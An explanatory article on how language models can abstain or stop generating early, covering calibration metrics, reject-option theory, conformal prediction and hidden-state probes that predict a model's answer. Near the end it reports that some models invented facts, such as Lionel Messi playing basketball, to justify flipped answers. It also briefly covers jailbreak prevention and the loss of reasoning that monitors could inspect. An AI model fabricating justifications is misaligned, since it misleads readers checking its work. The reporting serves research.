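# How language models can decline or stop early to avoid unnecessary generation

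## What abstaining, stopping early and calibrated confidence mean

A language model system abstains when it withholds an answer, either by replying "I don't know" or by passing the question to a fallback such as a stronger model or a person. Early stopping means ending generation before the model would have ended it, either to answer at once or to abstain. Both depend on an estimate of whether the answer is, or will be, correct. Any number used as this estimate is a confidence signal. The signal is calibrated if it matches how often answers are correct, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

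Pattern classifiers have had a "don't know" option since the 1950s. Their designers added it to reduce errors. It saved little computation, because a classifier usually does the same amount of work whether or not it is sure. A language model may write thousands of words before it reaches an answer, so abstaining early can also save most of the computation. If the model abstains only after it has produced an answer, it still spares the reader a mistake, but it has already done the computation.

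### Why each token costs something

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the prompt and all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a text of n tokens is therefore a chain of conditional probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

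A language model computes the probability of each token from the tokens before it, so generating n tokens takes n passes through the network, one after another. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), a thesis on faster generation, explains that no optimisation that respects this dependence can skip a pass. Later tokens also tend to take more resources than early ones, because the model stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache and has to read all of it for each new token. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) reports measurements in which energy per token rises gradually as an answer grows, though some attention designs nearly remove the increase.

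Commercial services charge for each input and output token, but energy use doesn't track token counts as simply. Yang and Armour (2026) measured the energy used by graphics processors serving 86 open models in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*. With the same weights and hardware, turning on "thinking", the mode in which a model writes a reasoning trace before its final answer, multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. In each of their three hardware classes, at least one model with thinking off came within five points of the best score while using a sixth to a quarter of the energy. When they allowed longer outputs, the late tokens took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as earlier ones. One likely reason is that shorter requests finish first, leaving fewer requests to share the processor.

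Token counts are only a rough proxy for energy use. They ranked 18–24% of Yang and Armour's model pairs in the wrong order, and two models with nearly equal counts differed 23-fold in energy use. This is mostly a problem when comparing different models. Stopping one model early removes its late tokens, which if anything use more energy than its earlier ones.

Much of a reasoning trace is needed to produce the answer, but a model can waste tokens in two ways. It may reach the right number after 600 tokens and spend another 2,000 rechecking it, in which case removing the rechecking wouldn't reduce accuracy. Or it may write 2,600 tokens and end with a wrong answer, in which case all the text is wasted and the reader also has to deal with an error. Stopping early and answering works in the first case, but in the second it saves tokens and still gives a wrong answer. Because rechecking does sometimes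 catch an error, both kinds of waste are obvious only in hindsight, so a system has to predict waste to avoid it.

### Where a system can step in

A system can decline a question before generating the first token, which takes almost no computation but leaves it with the least evidence for the decision. During generation, it can monitor the reasoning trace and cut it off. If it samples many attempts at the same question, it can drop the weak ones. After producing an answer, it can show or withhold it. Developers can also train the model to decline by itself.

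In *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey, Wen, Yao and colleagues sort abstention methods along similar lines. They found no research on abstention at the pretraining stage, where a model acquires most of its knowledge. They define abstention broadly, to include refusing harmful requests and questions that nobody could answer. It also includes the narrower case that matters most for wasted generation, where a good answer exists but the model is unlikely to produce it.

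Behaviour-conditioned inference means running, cutting short or skipping generation according to a prediction of what the model will do. The term is descriptive and has no settled technical definition. It covers two parts, prediction and action, and psychologists divide metacognition, the regulation of one's own thinking, in much the same way. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) calls these parts monitoring and control, and adds that researchers have not agreed on what metacognition means for a language model. The division is useful even without that word, because a model can carry an accurate signal that it is going to fail while nothing in the system acts on it.

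### Where the confidence comes from

Token probability is the signal that takes the least extra computation, since the model calculates it anyway. A system can multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or average their logarithms, and treat a high value as confidence. But this measures confidence only in a particular wording. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer but split the probability between them.

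Another approach is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which these percentages were often overconfident. Instead of asking for a number, the system can show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the raw scores (logits) that the model assigns to "True" and "False". If z is the score for "True" minus the score for "False", the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

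Agreement between sampled answers can be used to estimate confidence without access to the model's internals. The system asks the same question ten times and counts how many answers match, ideally grouping answers that say the same thing in different words. Generating ten answers instead of one is a drawback if the goal is to save computation, and a mistake that the model makes every time will look like certainty.

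A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally at each token. The probe can run before the model starts answering, because a hidden state exists as soon as the model has processed the question. A probe requires access to hidden states and training questions with known outcomes.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

Suppose a model answers ten questions and attaches these (invented) confidences:

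| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The average confidence is 94.5% but half the answers are wrong, so the signal is badly calibrated. Expected calibration error measures this by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, but two bins of five are enough for these ten answers. Answers A to E have an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 17 points. Answers F to J have an average confidence of 92% and an accuracy of 20%, a gap of 72 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these two gaps, 44.5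 points.

Yet the signal ranks the answers almost perfectly. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs, and only one is out of order (E is wrong at 95% confidence, and F is right at 94%). The AUROC is therefore 24/25, or 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

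A signal can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to show. A signal that gave all ten answers 50% confidence would have no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The flat 50% signal scores 0.25 and the signal in the table scores 0.43, where lower is better.

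Bad calibration is easier to repair than a bad ranking. Terven and colleagues fit a curve with two parameters, replacing the score z with αz + β before converting it to a probability. When α is positive, this keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't change the AUROC or repair a bad ranking. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked very poorly calibrated, but flattening their probabilities with a single adjustment, the same for three different tests, largely fixed the problem.

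The system can use a confidence threshold to decide whether to show each answer. If it shows only answers with at least 96% confidence, it shows A to D. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 40%, and its selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right, is 100%. Lowering the threshold to 94% raises coverage to 60% but reduces selective accuracy to 83%. With no threshold, coverage is 100% and selective accuracy is 50%. Selective risk is the share of shown answers that are wrong, so it is 0%, 17% and 50% in these three cases.

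### When answering is worth it

Which threshold is right depends on how much an error costs. Terven and colleagues use a scoring rule with one parameter, t, between 0 and 1. A correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t and abstention scores 0. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score from giving it is

$$p(1-t)+(1-p)(-t)=p-t$$

So the system should answer when p is greater than t and abstain when it is smaller. The penalty and the threshold are the same number, which makes the rule easy to remember. (At t = 0, which is how many tests mark, every guess with some chance of success pays.)

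At t = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, so one mistake cancels between five and six correct answers. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.25. In the table above, all ten confidences exceed 85%, so a system that trusted them would answer everything and score 5 × 0.15 − 5 × 0.85 = −3.5. Showing only A to D would have scored +0.6. The ranking was good enough for a positive score, but the rule compares p with a fixed number, so the miscalibrated confidences led the system to answer too many questions. With labelled examples, one could have found the cut at 96% directly, without treating the confidences as probabilities. If t changes from one question to the next, though, calibrated confidences remove the need to find a new cut each time.

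Now suppose each token carries a penalty of 0.00001 on the same scale, so that 4,000 tokens carry a penalty of 0.04. A system choosing between skipping a question and writing a 4,000-token answer should answer only if p is above 0.85 + 0.04 = 0.89. Once it has written 3,000 tokens, stopping can't undo their penalty, so only the remaining 1,000 count and the threshold falls to 0.86.

Deciding whether to stop and answer is a separate comparison, between the expected gain from more tokens and the penalty for generating them. For example, the current answer may be good enough to give, with a 90% chance of being right, and another 4,000 tokens may carry a penalty of 0.04. If those tokens would raise the chance to 92%, the gain is only 0.02, so the system should stop. If they would raise it to 95%, the gain is 0.05, so it should continue. Once the answer has settled, the gain is zero and any positive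 penalty is a reason to stop.

A low current estimate of success does not by itself justify stopping early. Suppose the estimate is 60%, well below the threshold, and 4,000 more tokens would move it to either 95% or 25%, with equal probability. The system can still abstain at the end, so it gains 0.10 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, an average of 0.05. The penalty for the extra tokens is 0.04, so continuing is barely worthwhile. If it took 6,000 tokens, the penalty would be 0.06 and the system should stop now. The decision depends on how likely more text is to raise the estimate above the threshold and how much text that would take, which is harder to predict than whether the current answer is right.

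### From Chow's reject option to language models

Chow set out this rule, without the token penalty, in papers from 1957 and 1970. They consider a classifier that receives one penalty for an error and a smaller one for rejecting an input. The best policy is to reject whenever the expected loss from predicting exceeds the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.15 for abstaining, the classifier should answer only when p is above 0.85. This is the same rule as the t = 0.85 scoring above, on a different scale.

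Often nobody can say how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. One can then fix a maximum error rate and answer as many questions as possible, or fix the coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all these formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, which predicts when the expected loss is below a cut-off, rejects when it is above, and if necessary chooses at random, with a set probability, when it is exactly equal. The formulations differ only in where they place the cut-off. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, which they never are with a language model, but it explains why methods with different stated aims keep ending in a threshold on one number.

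El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name selective classification and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage. They asked when a classifier can avoid all errors and still answer some inputs. If a finite set of candidates contains a perfect classifier, it is enough to answer only when all the candidates that fit the training data agree. This strategy never errs, and the share of inputs it rejects shrinks as the training data grow. With infinite sets, even of simple linear classifiers, there are data distributions for which guaranteeing zero error means rejecting every input.

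Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to networks that were already trained. They sorted labelled examples by confidence and searched for a threshold at which a statistical bound on the error among accepted examples fell below the target. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee 2% error with probability 99.9% while answering almost 60% of the time, with five guesses allowed per picture. They used the confidence signal only to rank examples, so its values did not have to be true probabilities. The choice of signal still mattered a lot. When the network had one guess per picture and answered 60% of the time, using its largest output probability as the signal gave 10% error. A more elaborate measure, based on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network,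 gave more than 20%.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied how well calibration carries over from classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, to models that write text. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, and the large ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model seemed biased against choosing it. This is slightly worrying for abstention, because choosing "none of the above" is about as close as a multiple-choice test comes to declining.

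They studied two scores for free-form answers. The first, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked the true-or-false question described earlier about an answer it has proposed. Answers with P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be correct than answers in general, and the advantage grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, the score tended to be near 50%. Adding examples seemed to improve calibration much more than ranking. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the question also helped, more on short answers than on code or mathematics.

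P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of how likely it is to answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict what share would be correct. The results below are for the 52-billion-parameter model, trained either on trivia only or on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python functions together. Neither training set included school mathematics.

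| Test | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Real arithmetic data show the same pattern as the ten-answer example. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) separated the sums the model could do from those it could not better than it separated trivia questions, yet its probabilities were still poor. Training on arithmetic cut the Brier score to less than a quarter of its earlier value, although the ranking had little room to improve. On story completion, the trivia-trained score was low for nearly everything and did worse than always predicting 50%. P(IK) was mostly underconfident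 on tasks outside its training, but after broader training it was overconfident on school mathematics, so even the direction of the error is unreliable.

P(IK) might detect hard questions in general rather than what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data and found that each was slightly better at predicting its own results than the other's. The score can also reflect luck. For example, a model that names random integers below 100 will satisfy a request for a composite number about three times in four. This may not matter much for saving tokens, because a filter that detects only difficulty would still skip questions the model was going to get wrong.

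### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a guarantee about new questions, which a threshold chosen by eye lacks. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the method with a classifier. It uses about 500 labelled examples that the model never saw in training. Each example's score is one minus the probability the model gave to the true label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The threshold is the value that 90% of these scores fall below, with a small correction for the finite number of examples. For a new input, the method outputs every label whose score falls below the threshold. The resulting set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%.

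This holds for any model and any signal, however bad, as long as the new example is of the same kind as the old ones. Its score is then equally likely to land at any position among theirs, so it lands in the worst tenth about a tenth of the time. A bad signal makes the sets less useful, and if the scores are noise, the sets become too large to be informative.

Prediction sets are hard to build for a language model because free text has no fixed list of labels and one correct answer can be worded many ways. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes abstention as a promising way around the problem. The system gives one answer or none, depending on a threshold set with held-out examples. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies this to reasoning, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. It uses conformal risk control to pick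 a threshold that keeps the expected loss under a chosen limit.

The conformal limit applies to the chance, across all questions, that the system answers and is wrong, not to the error rate among the answers people see. If the limit is 5% and the system answers 20% of questions, a quarter of the visible answers could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. A system that always abstains also satisfies the limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound applies to the visible answers, which is usually what a user cares about. The conformal limit is also an average over draws of the calibration examples and the new question, so the error rate may be higher on hard topics if it is low enough on easy ones.

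The guarantee also requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together leaves their joint probability unchanged. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, notes that this is a weaker condition than the usual assumption of independent draws from a single distribution, but it is still easy to violate. A threshold set on trivia carries no guarantee for legal questions, or for next month's trivia if users have started to ask harder questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a system that tunes its threshold on held-out examples in the spirit of conformal prediction, but the paper claims no conformal guarantee for the result.

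## Predicting what the model will do before it writes a word

Once a language model has read a question, its hidden state often contains enough information to predict the answer the model will give after writing out its reasoning. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained a probe to predict the model's behavior from that state. When the probe was confident enough, the system returned its prediction without having the model write anything.

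One of the multiple-choice questions asks whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit bone or resorb it. The prompt ends with "Explanation:". Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote that osteoclasts break down bone tissue and are responsible for "bone reabsorption", and then chose option B, which is correct. The probe has to predict this choice from the colon, before the model writes "reabsorption", the word at which a reader could guess it.

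A model computes its hidden state in a series of layers, each of which revises the output of the one before. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on each prompt and record the hidden state at the last token. Ashok and May took it from layer 18 of the model's 32.
2. Let the model write its explanation and answer, and label the hidden state with that answer. The osteoclast prompt gets the label B because the model chose B, whether or not B is right, so nobody has to mark the answers.
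3. Train a linear probe on these pairs. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the totals into a probability for each option.
4. On held-out questions, find the lowest threshold at which the probe's predictions match the model's answers at least 90% of the time, counting only questions where the probe's highest probability reaches the threshold.
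5. For a new question, return the probe's prediction if its probability reaches the threshold. Otherwise, let the model write its explanation and answer as usual.

If no threshold reaches 90%, the model generates every time. Fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough. The choice of token mattered more. On one reading-comprehension test, probes on the first quarter of the question's tokens did little better than chance, and agreement with the model jumped at the final tokens. The early probes were slightly more confident than the late ones despite being less accurate. Probes on early layers also did badly, and the best layer was a middle or late one, depending on the dataset.

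### How much generation the probe saves

Ashok and May tested the method on 27 text-classification datasets, covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, news topics, toxic comments and fact checking. It reduced the number of passes through the network by 65% on average, but by only 4.7% on the worst dataset. Accuracy rose by 0.46 points on average, and the largest loss was 1.34 points.

A probe's prediction of the model's answer can be right more often than the answer itself. Suppose the system accepts the probe's prediction on 600 of 1,000 two-option questions, and 60 of those predictions differ from what the model would have said. If the model would have been wrong on 35 of the 60, the probe corrects 35 answers and gets 25 wrong that the model would have gotten right, so accuracy rises by one point. If the model would have been right on all 60, accuracy falls by six points, the largest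 drop that 60 disagreements can cause.

Ashok and May found that the probe's mismatches tended to fall on questions the model was more likely to get wrong anyway. This correlation is enough to reduce the loss, but accuracy on a two-option task rises only if the model is wrong on more than half of the mismatches. Most of the tasks had two options, because Ashok and May cut the multiple-choice questions down to the right answer and one random wrong one, and reduced the sentiment labels to positive and negative. With four options, a mismatch may only replace one wrong answer with another.

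Reasoning can also make a small model less accurate. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B to spot anachronisms. It was right 78% of the time when it answered directly and 67% when it reasoned first.

The 65% figure compares Ashok and May's system only with a model that always explains itself. Asking the model for just the answer would also save nearly all the tokens, and on tasks such as sentiment it might lose little accuracy. The probe is worth having if it can identify the questions on which reasoning makes no difference, but the average saving doesn't show whether it can.

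They also tested the probe on unfamiliar data. For each multiple-choice and sentiment dataset, they trained it and set its threshold on the other datasets of the same kind. The method saved 81% on average and lost 2.3 points of accuracy. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, it saved 68% and lost 0.4 points. The 81% and the earlier 65% cover different sets of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but the larger saving and larger loss are consistent with a probe that is overconfident on unfamiliar data.

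### Predicting abstention, format errors and low confidence

A probe can predict features of a model's written answer, but it can't replace that answer because it can only return one of a fixed list of labels. Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether the model would decline a question, break a required format or give an answer with low confidence.

| Behaviour | Test | Share of cases where the system accepts the prediction | Agreement on those cases |
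|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing malicious requests | WildJailbreak | 83% | over 90% |
| Declining unanswerable questions | SelfAware | 44% | over 90% |
| Declining unanswerable questions | KnownUnknown | 15% | over 90% |
| Failing to produce a set JSON structure | Three question-answering sets | over 8% on two, none on the third | at least 84% |
| Low confidence | The same three sets | about 4% | high |

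Only a prediction that the model will decline saves tokens, because the system can then decline at once and skip the reasoning. The model still has to write any answer the probe predicts, so these shares don't measure savings. An agreement rate that pools both predictions can also be high even when the "will decline" predictions are often wrong. Suppose the system accepts 100 predictions, of which 80 are "will answer" and 20 are "will decline". If 76 of the first group and 14 of the second are right, agreement is 90%, but the model would have answered six of the 20 questions the system declined.

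The low-confidence result is the weakest, and the way Ashok and May set up the test weakens it further. In one version, the model had to describe itself as confident or unsure. In the other, they measured perplexity, or how improbable the model's own tokens were on average, and kept only the highest and lowest quarters of answers. Real traffic includes the middle half, where the two classes are hardest to tell apart.

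The later version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, from NeurIPS 2025, adds an early-warning system for harmful requests. The system reduces jailbreaking (using a prompt to get the model to comply with a request it should refuse) by 91%. Besides saving tokens, early prediction lets the system step in before the model writes any harmful text. But the 91% figure can't be judged without knowing what share of harmless requests the system also blocks, since blocking every request would reduce jailbreaking by 100%.

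### What the threshold guarantees

Ashok and May present their threshold as a form of conformal prediction and claim "provable bounds on the estimation error" in the NeurIPS abstract. The rule in the first version of the paper doesn't provide such a bound.

Applied to the probe, standard conformal prediction gives each of n held-out examples a score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the probe gave to what the model really did. For a permitted error rate α, the threshold is

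$$\hat q=\text{the }\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest of } s_1,\dots,s_n$$

With 100 examples and α = 0.1, this is the 91st smallest score, and a new score is no higher than that with a probability of at least 91/101, or just over 90%. The prediction set C(x) therefore contains the true label y with the promised probability:

$$P(y\in C(x))\ge 1-\alpha$$

Like the conformal limit on abstention, this guarantee applies to all questions together. It doesn't separately limit errors on questions where the set contains exactly one label, the only ones where the system can skip generation. For example, suppose that on 600 of 1,000 two-option questions, the probe's confidence is too low to exclude either option, so the set contains both and always includes the true label. On the other 400, the set contains one option, which is wrong 100 times. The sets contain the true label for 900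 of the 1,000 questions, as guaranteed, but a quarter of the usable predictions are wrong.

Ashok and May argue that their sets contain either one label or none, and that an empty set means that the model should generate. An empty set never contains the true label, however, so it counts as an error. A 90% guarantee would allow at most about 10% of the sets to be empty. In the multiple-choice experiments, the system left 63% of questions to the model on average, so this guarantee can't be the one that applies. (The notation hides the problem. In the paper's quantile formula α is the permitted error rate, and in its experiments α = 0.9 is the required agreement.)

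The experiments use the simpler rule in step 4. If the probe's highest probability on held-out example i is p_i, its prediction is ĉ_i and the model's answer is c_i, the rule takes the lowest q for which

$$\frac{\text{number of examples with } p_i\ge q \text{ and } \hat c_i=c_i}{\text{number of examples with } p_i\ge q}\ge 0.9$$

This measures agreement on the cases that matter, those where the system accepts the prediction, but it uses the same examples to choose q and makes no finite-sample correction for luck. Suppose the true agreement above some threshold is 85% and 50 held-out examples lie above it. There is still about a 22% chance that at least 45 of them will match, which is enough to pass a 90% target. The rule also tries many thresholds and keeps the lowest that passes, which makes a lucky pass more likely. With thousands of held-out examples above the threshold, the problem nearly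 disappears. Ashok and May had up to 50,000 examples per dataset for training and validation, so the error on their larger datasets is probably small. But the shortfall can be noticeable, as on one of the JSON tests, where agreement was 84% and the target was 90%.

Replacing this rule with a standard conformal one isn't straightforward. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that conformal risk control requires a monotone loss, meaning one that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. The error rate among accepted predictions, however, can move in both directions. In the ten-answer example from the previous section, raising the threshold from 94% to 95% removes a correct answer and lowers selective accuracy from 83% to 80%. Raising it to 96% removes a wrong answer and increases accuracy to 100%.

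*Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026), which predicts numbers instead of labels, gives another reason. Choosing which cases to accept breaks exchangeability, because the accepted cases no longer resemble the full calibration set. The paper suggests calibrating only on accepted cases. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) makes acceptance part of the problem, with one threshold for accepting cases and another for the size of the prediction set on those cases. For a system that returns one label or none, Geifman and El-Yaniv's older bound already covers the error among accepted predictions. Any of these methods would give Ashok and May's system a firmer basis, though it would probably accept fewer predictions.

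### Predicting an answer and predicting that it is correct

Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would only limit how often the probe's prediction differs from the model's answer. If Llama was going to answer, wrongly, that osteoclasts deposit bone, a perfect probe would have returned the same answer. Predicting the answer lets a system give it early, but to decide when to abstain or use a fallback, the system has to predict whether the answer will be correct.

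Ashok and May trained probes on the multiple-choice questions to predict when the model would be wrong, but the probes performed near chance. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can only use what the hidden state already encodes, and that the model can't identify its own errors without outside knowledge.

The two-option format may have made the task unusually hard, though. If a probe could confidently predict that the model would answer wrongly, the other option would have to be right, so the hidden state would in effect contain the correct answer that the model was about to miss. With an open-ended question, a probe may be able to detect that the model has never encountered the relevant fact, even though neither could supply it. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) score, for example, did predict success on trivia.

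Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, got similar results with linear probes on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other tests of knowledge, and predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. The probes did worse on mathematics. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, reported an AUROC of only 0.6 to 0.7 for those probes on school word problems.

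Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their own probes on mathematics and programming problems that a model had passed or failed. One model they studied was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort. The table gives its results on mathematics, where each answer was the majority choice from five attempts. The last column gives a baseline that uses only the words in the question.

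| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, small neural network | AUROC, question words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

As the model reasons for longer, it solves more problems, but the linear probe gets worse at predicting which ones. The baseline also gets worse, so part of the decline probably occurs because the remaining failures are fewer and harder to predict from the question. The neural network recovers much of the lost performance at high effort, but it did not when Lugoloobi and colleagues had it predict the success rate on each problem instead of a pass or fail. It is therefore hard to know how much of the signal remains.

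The hidden state encoded how hard human students found a problem much more clearly, and this hardly changed with reasoning effort. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A system that declined questions because they looked hard would therefore decline many that the model gets right.

An imperfect prediction can still save money if the fallback is another model. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave each model in a small pool its own probe and sent each question to the model with the highest value of p − λc. Here p is the predicted chance of success, c is the model's expected cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this method matched the 92% accuracy of always using GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and cost about 70% less. On easier school problems, the method picked a small mathematics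 model that scored 94.5% at $0.34, while the high-effort model scored 94.4% at $2.40. Each probe needs the hidden state of its own model, so every model in the pool has to process the question before the system can choose one. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code.

### Models trained to reason

Ashok and May found that agreement rose with model size across Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also reproduced the effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Longer outputs were slightly harder to predict, with a correlation of about −0.06 between output length and agreement. Most of the outputs were short explanations, so this is a weak test for outputs of thousands of tokens.

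The closest replication, by Cox and colleagues, helps to explain when the method works. They probed five small models at the last token before the reasoning, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. These are the results for the largest, Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC for predicting the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
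| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe's accuracy falls from nearly perfect on questions where reasoning adds nothing to its lowest on questions where reasoning helps most. This makes the probe safer to use, since a sensible threshold will leave more of the deduction questions to the model. But it also limits how much the probe saves, because the tokens it saves most reliably are ones the model could have skipped without a probe.

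While the model was writing, Cox and colleagues also shifted its hidden states in the direction the probe had learned. This often flipped the final answer, more often than random shifts of the same size did, so the direction affects the answer and doesn't merely correlate with it. They applied the shift at every token, including the answer itself, so some flips may come from pushing the model towards a particular final word.

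On GPT-OSS-20B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and changing the hidden states had almost no effect. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models work out most of the answer while reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models including Qwen3 along their reasoning traces and found examples consistent with this, where accuracy in predicting the final answer rose suddenly partway through.

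*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that, on GPT-OSS and the much larger DeepSeek-R1, linear probes on single tokens predicted the final answer at close to chance, whereas probes that combined information from many tokens succeeded. This is limited evidence against Ashok and May's method, because the linear probes had to work at arbitrary points in a long trace, while their method only has to work at one fixed point before it. But together with the GPT-OSS results from Cox and colleagues, it makes a 65% saving look unlikely on models that reason at length about hard problems.

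Waiting for more text can give a better signal. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained a copy of a reasoning model to read one complete trace and predict how often the original would give the same answer if run again. Removing the reasoning from the input made its predictions worse. It predicted better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did from the same traces, using less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated compute. This avoids running the model again, but the first trace must already be complete. Probes that run during generation don't need a complete trace, but their alarms can come too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) found that a Mistral model had usually begun to repeat itself by the time of the alarm.

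### The missing explanation

When the system accepts the probe's prediction on the osteoclast question, the user gets only the letter B. The model never writes that osteoclasts break down bone, so there is no claim to check against a textbook and no reasoning for a monitoring system to inspect.

This matters more if the explanation would have reflected how the model reached its answer. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, models whose answers had flipped sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases they gave correct premises but drew the opposite conclusion. An explanation written after the answer has settled is poor evidence of how the model chose it, but readers can still check it, and an invented fact about Messi makes the error much easier to notice than a wrong answer letter alone.

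## Whether models use their own confidence when they decide to decline

In psychologists' terms, monitoring one's own thinking does not guarantee control over it. A student may notice that she hasn't learned chapter four and close the book anyway. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which language models contained information that predicted whether they would succeed but did not adjust their behaviour accordingly.

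If a probe can read a model's confidence from its hidden state, the information is there, but the model may not use it when deciding whether to decline. To find out, an experimenter has to change the confidence signal and see whether the decision changes too. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

### The experiment

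They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions, and turned them into multiple choice. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offers Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". The experiment has four phases:

1. The model must choose one of the four options. The researchers record the probability of its choice. In a separate request, they show the model its answer and ask how confident it is, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
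2. The same questions come with a fifth option, which is to decline.
3. The fifth option stays, and the researchers alter the model's hidden states while it processes 500 of the questions.
4. The prompt tells the model to decline if its confidence is below a threshold, which the researchers vary from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

The researchers calibrated the recorded probabilities on 1,000 other questions. Below, "token confidence" means the calibrated probability. It comes from the phase in which the model could not decline, so the option to decline can't have influenced it.

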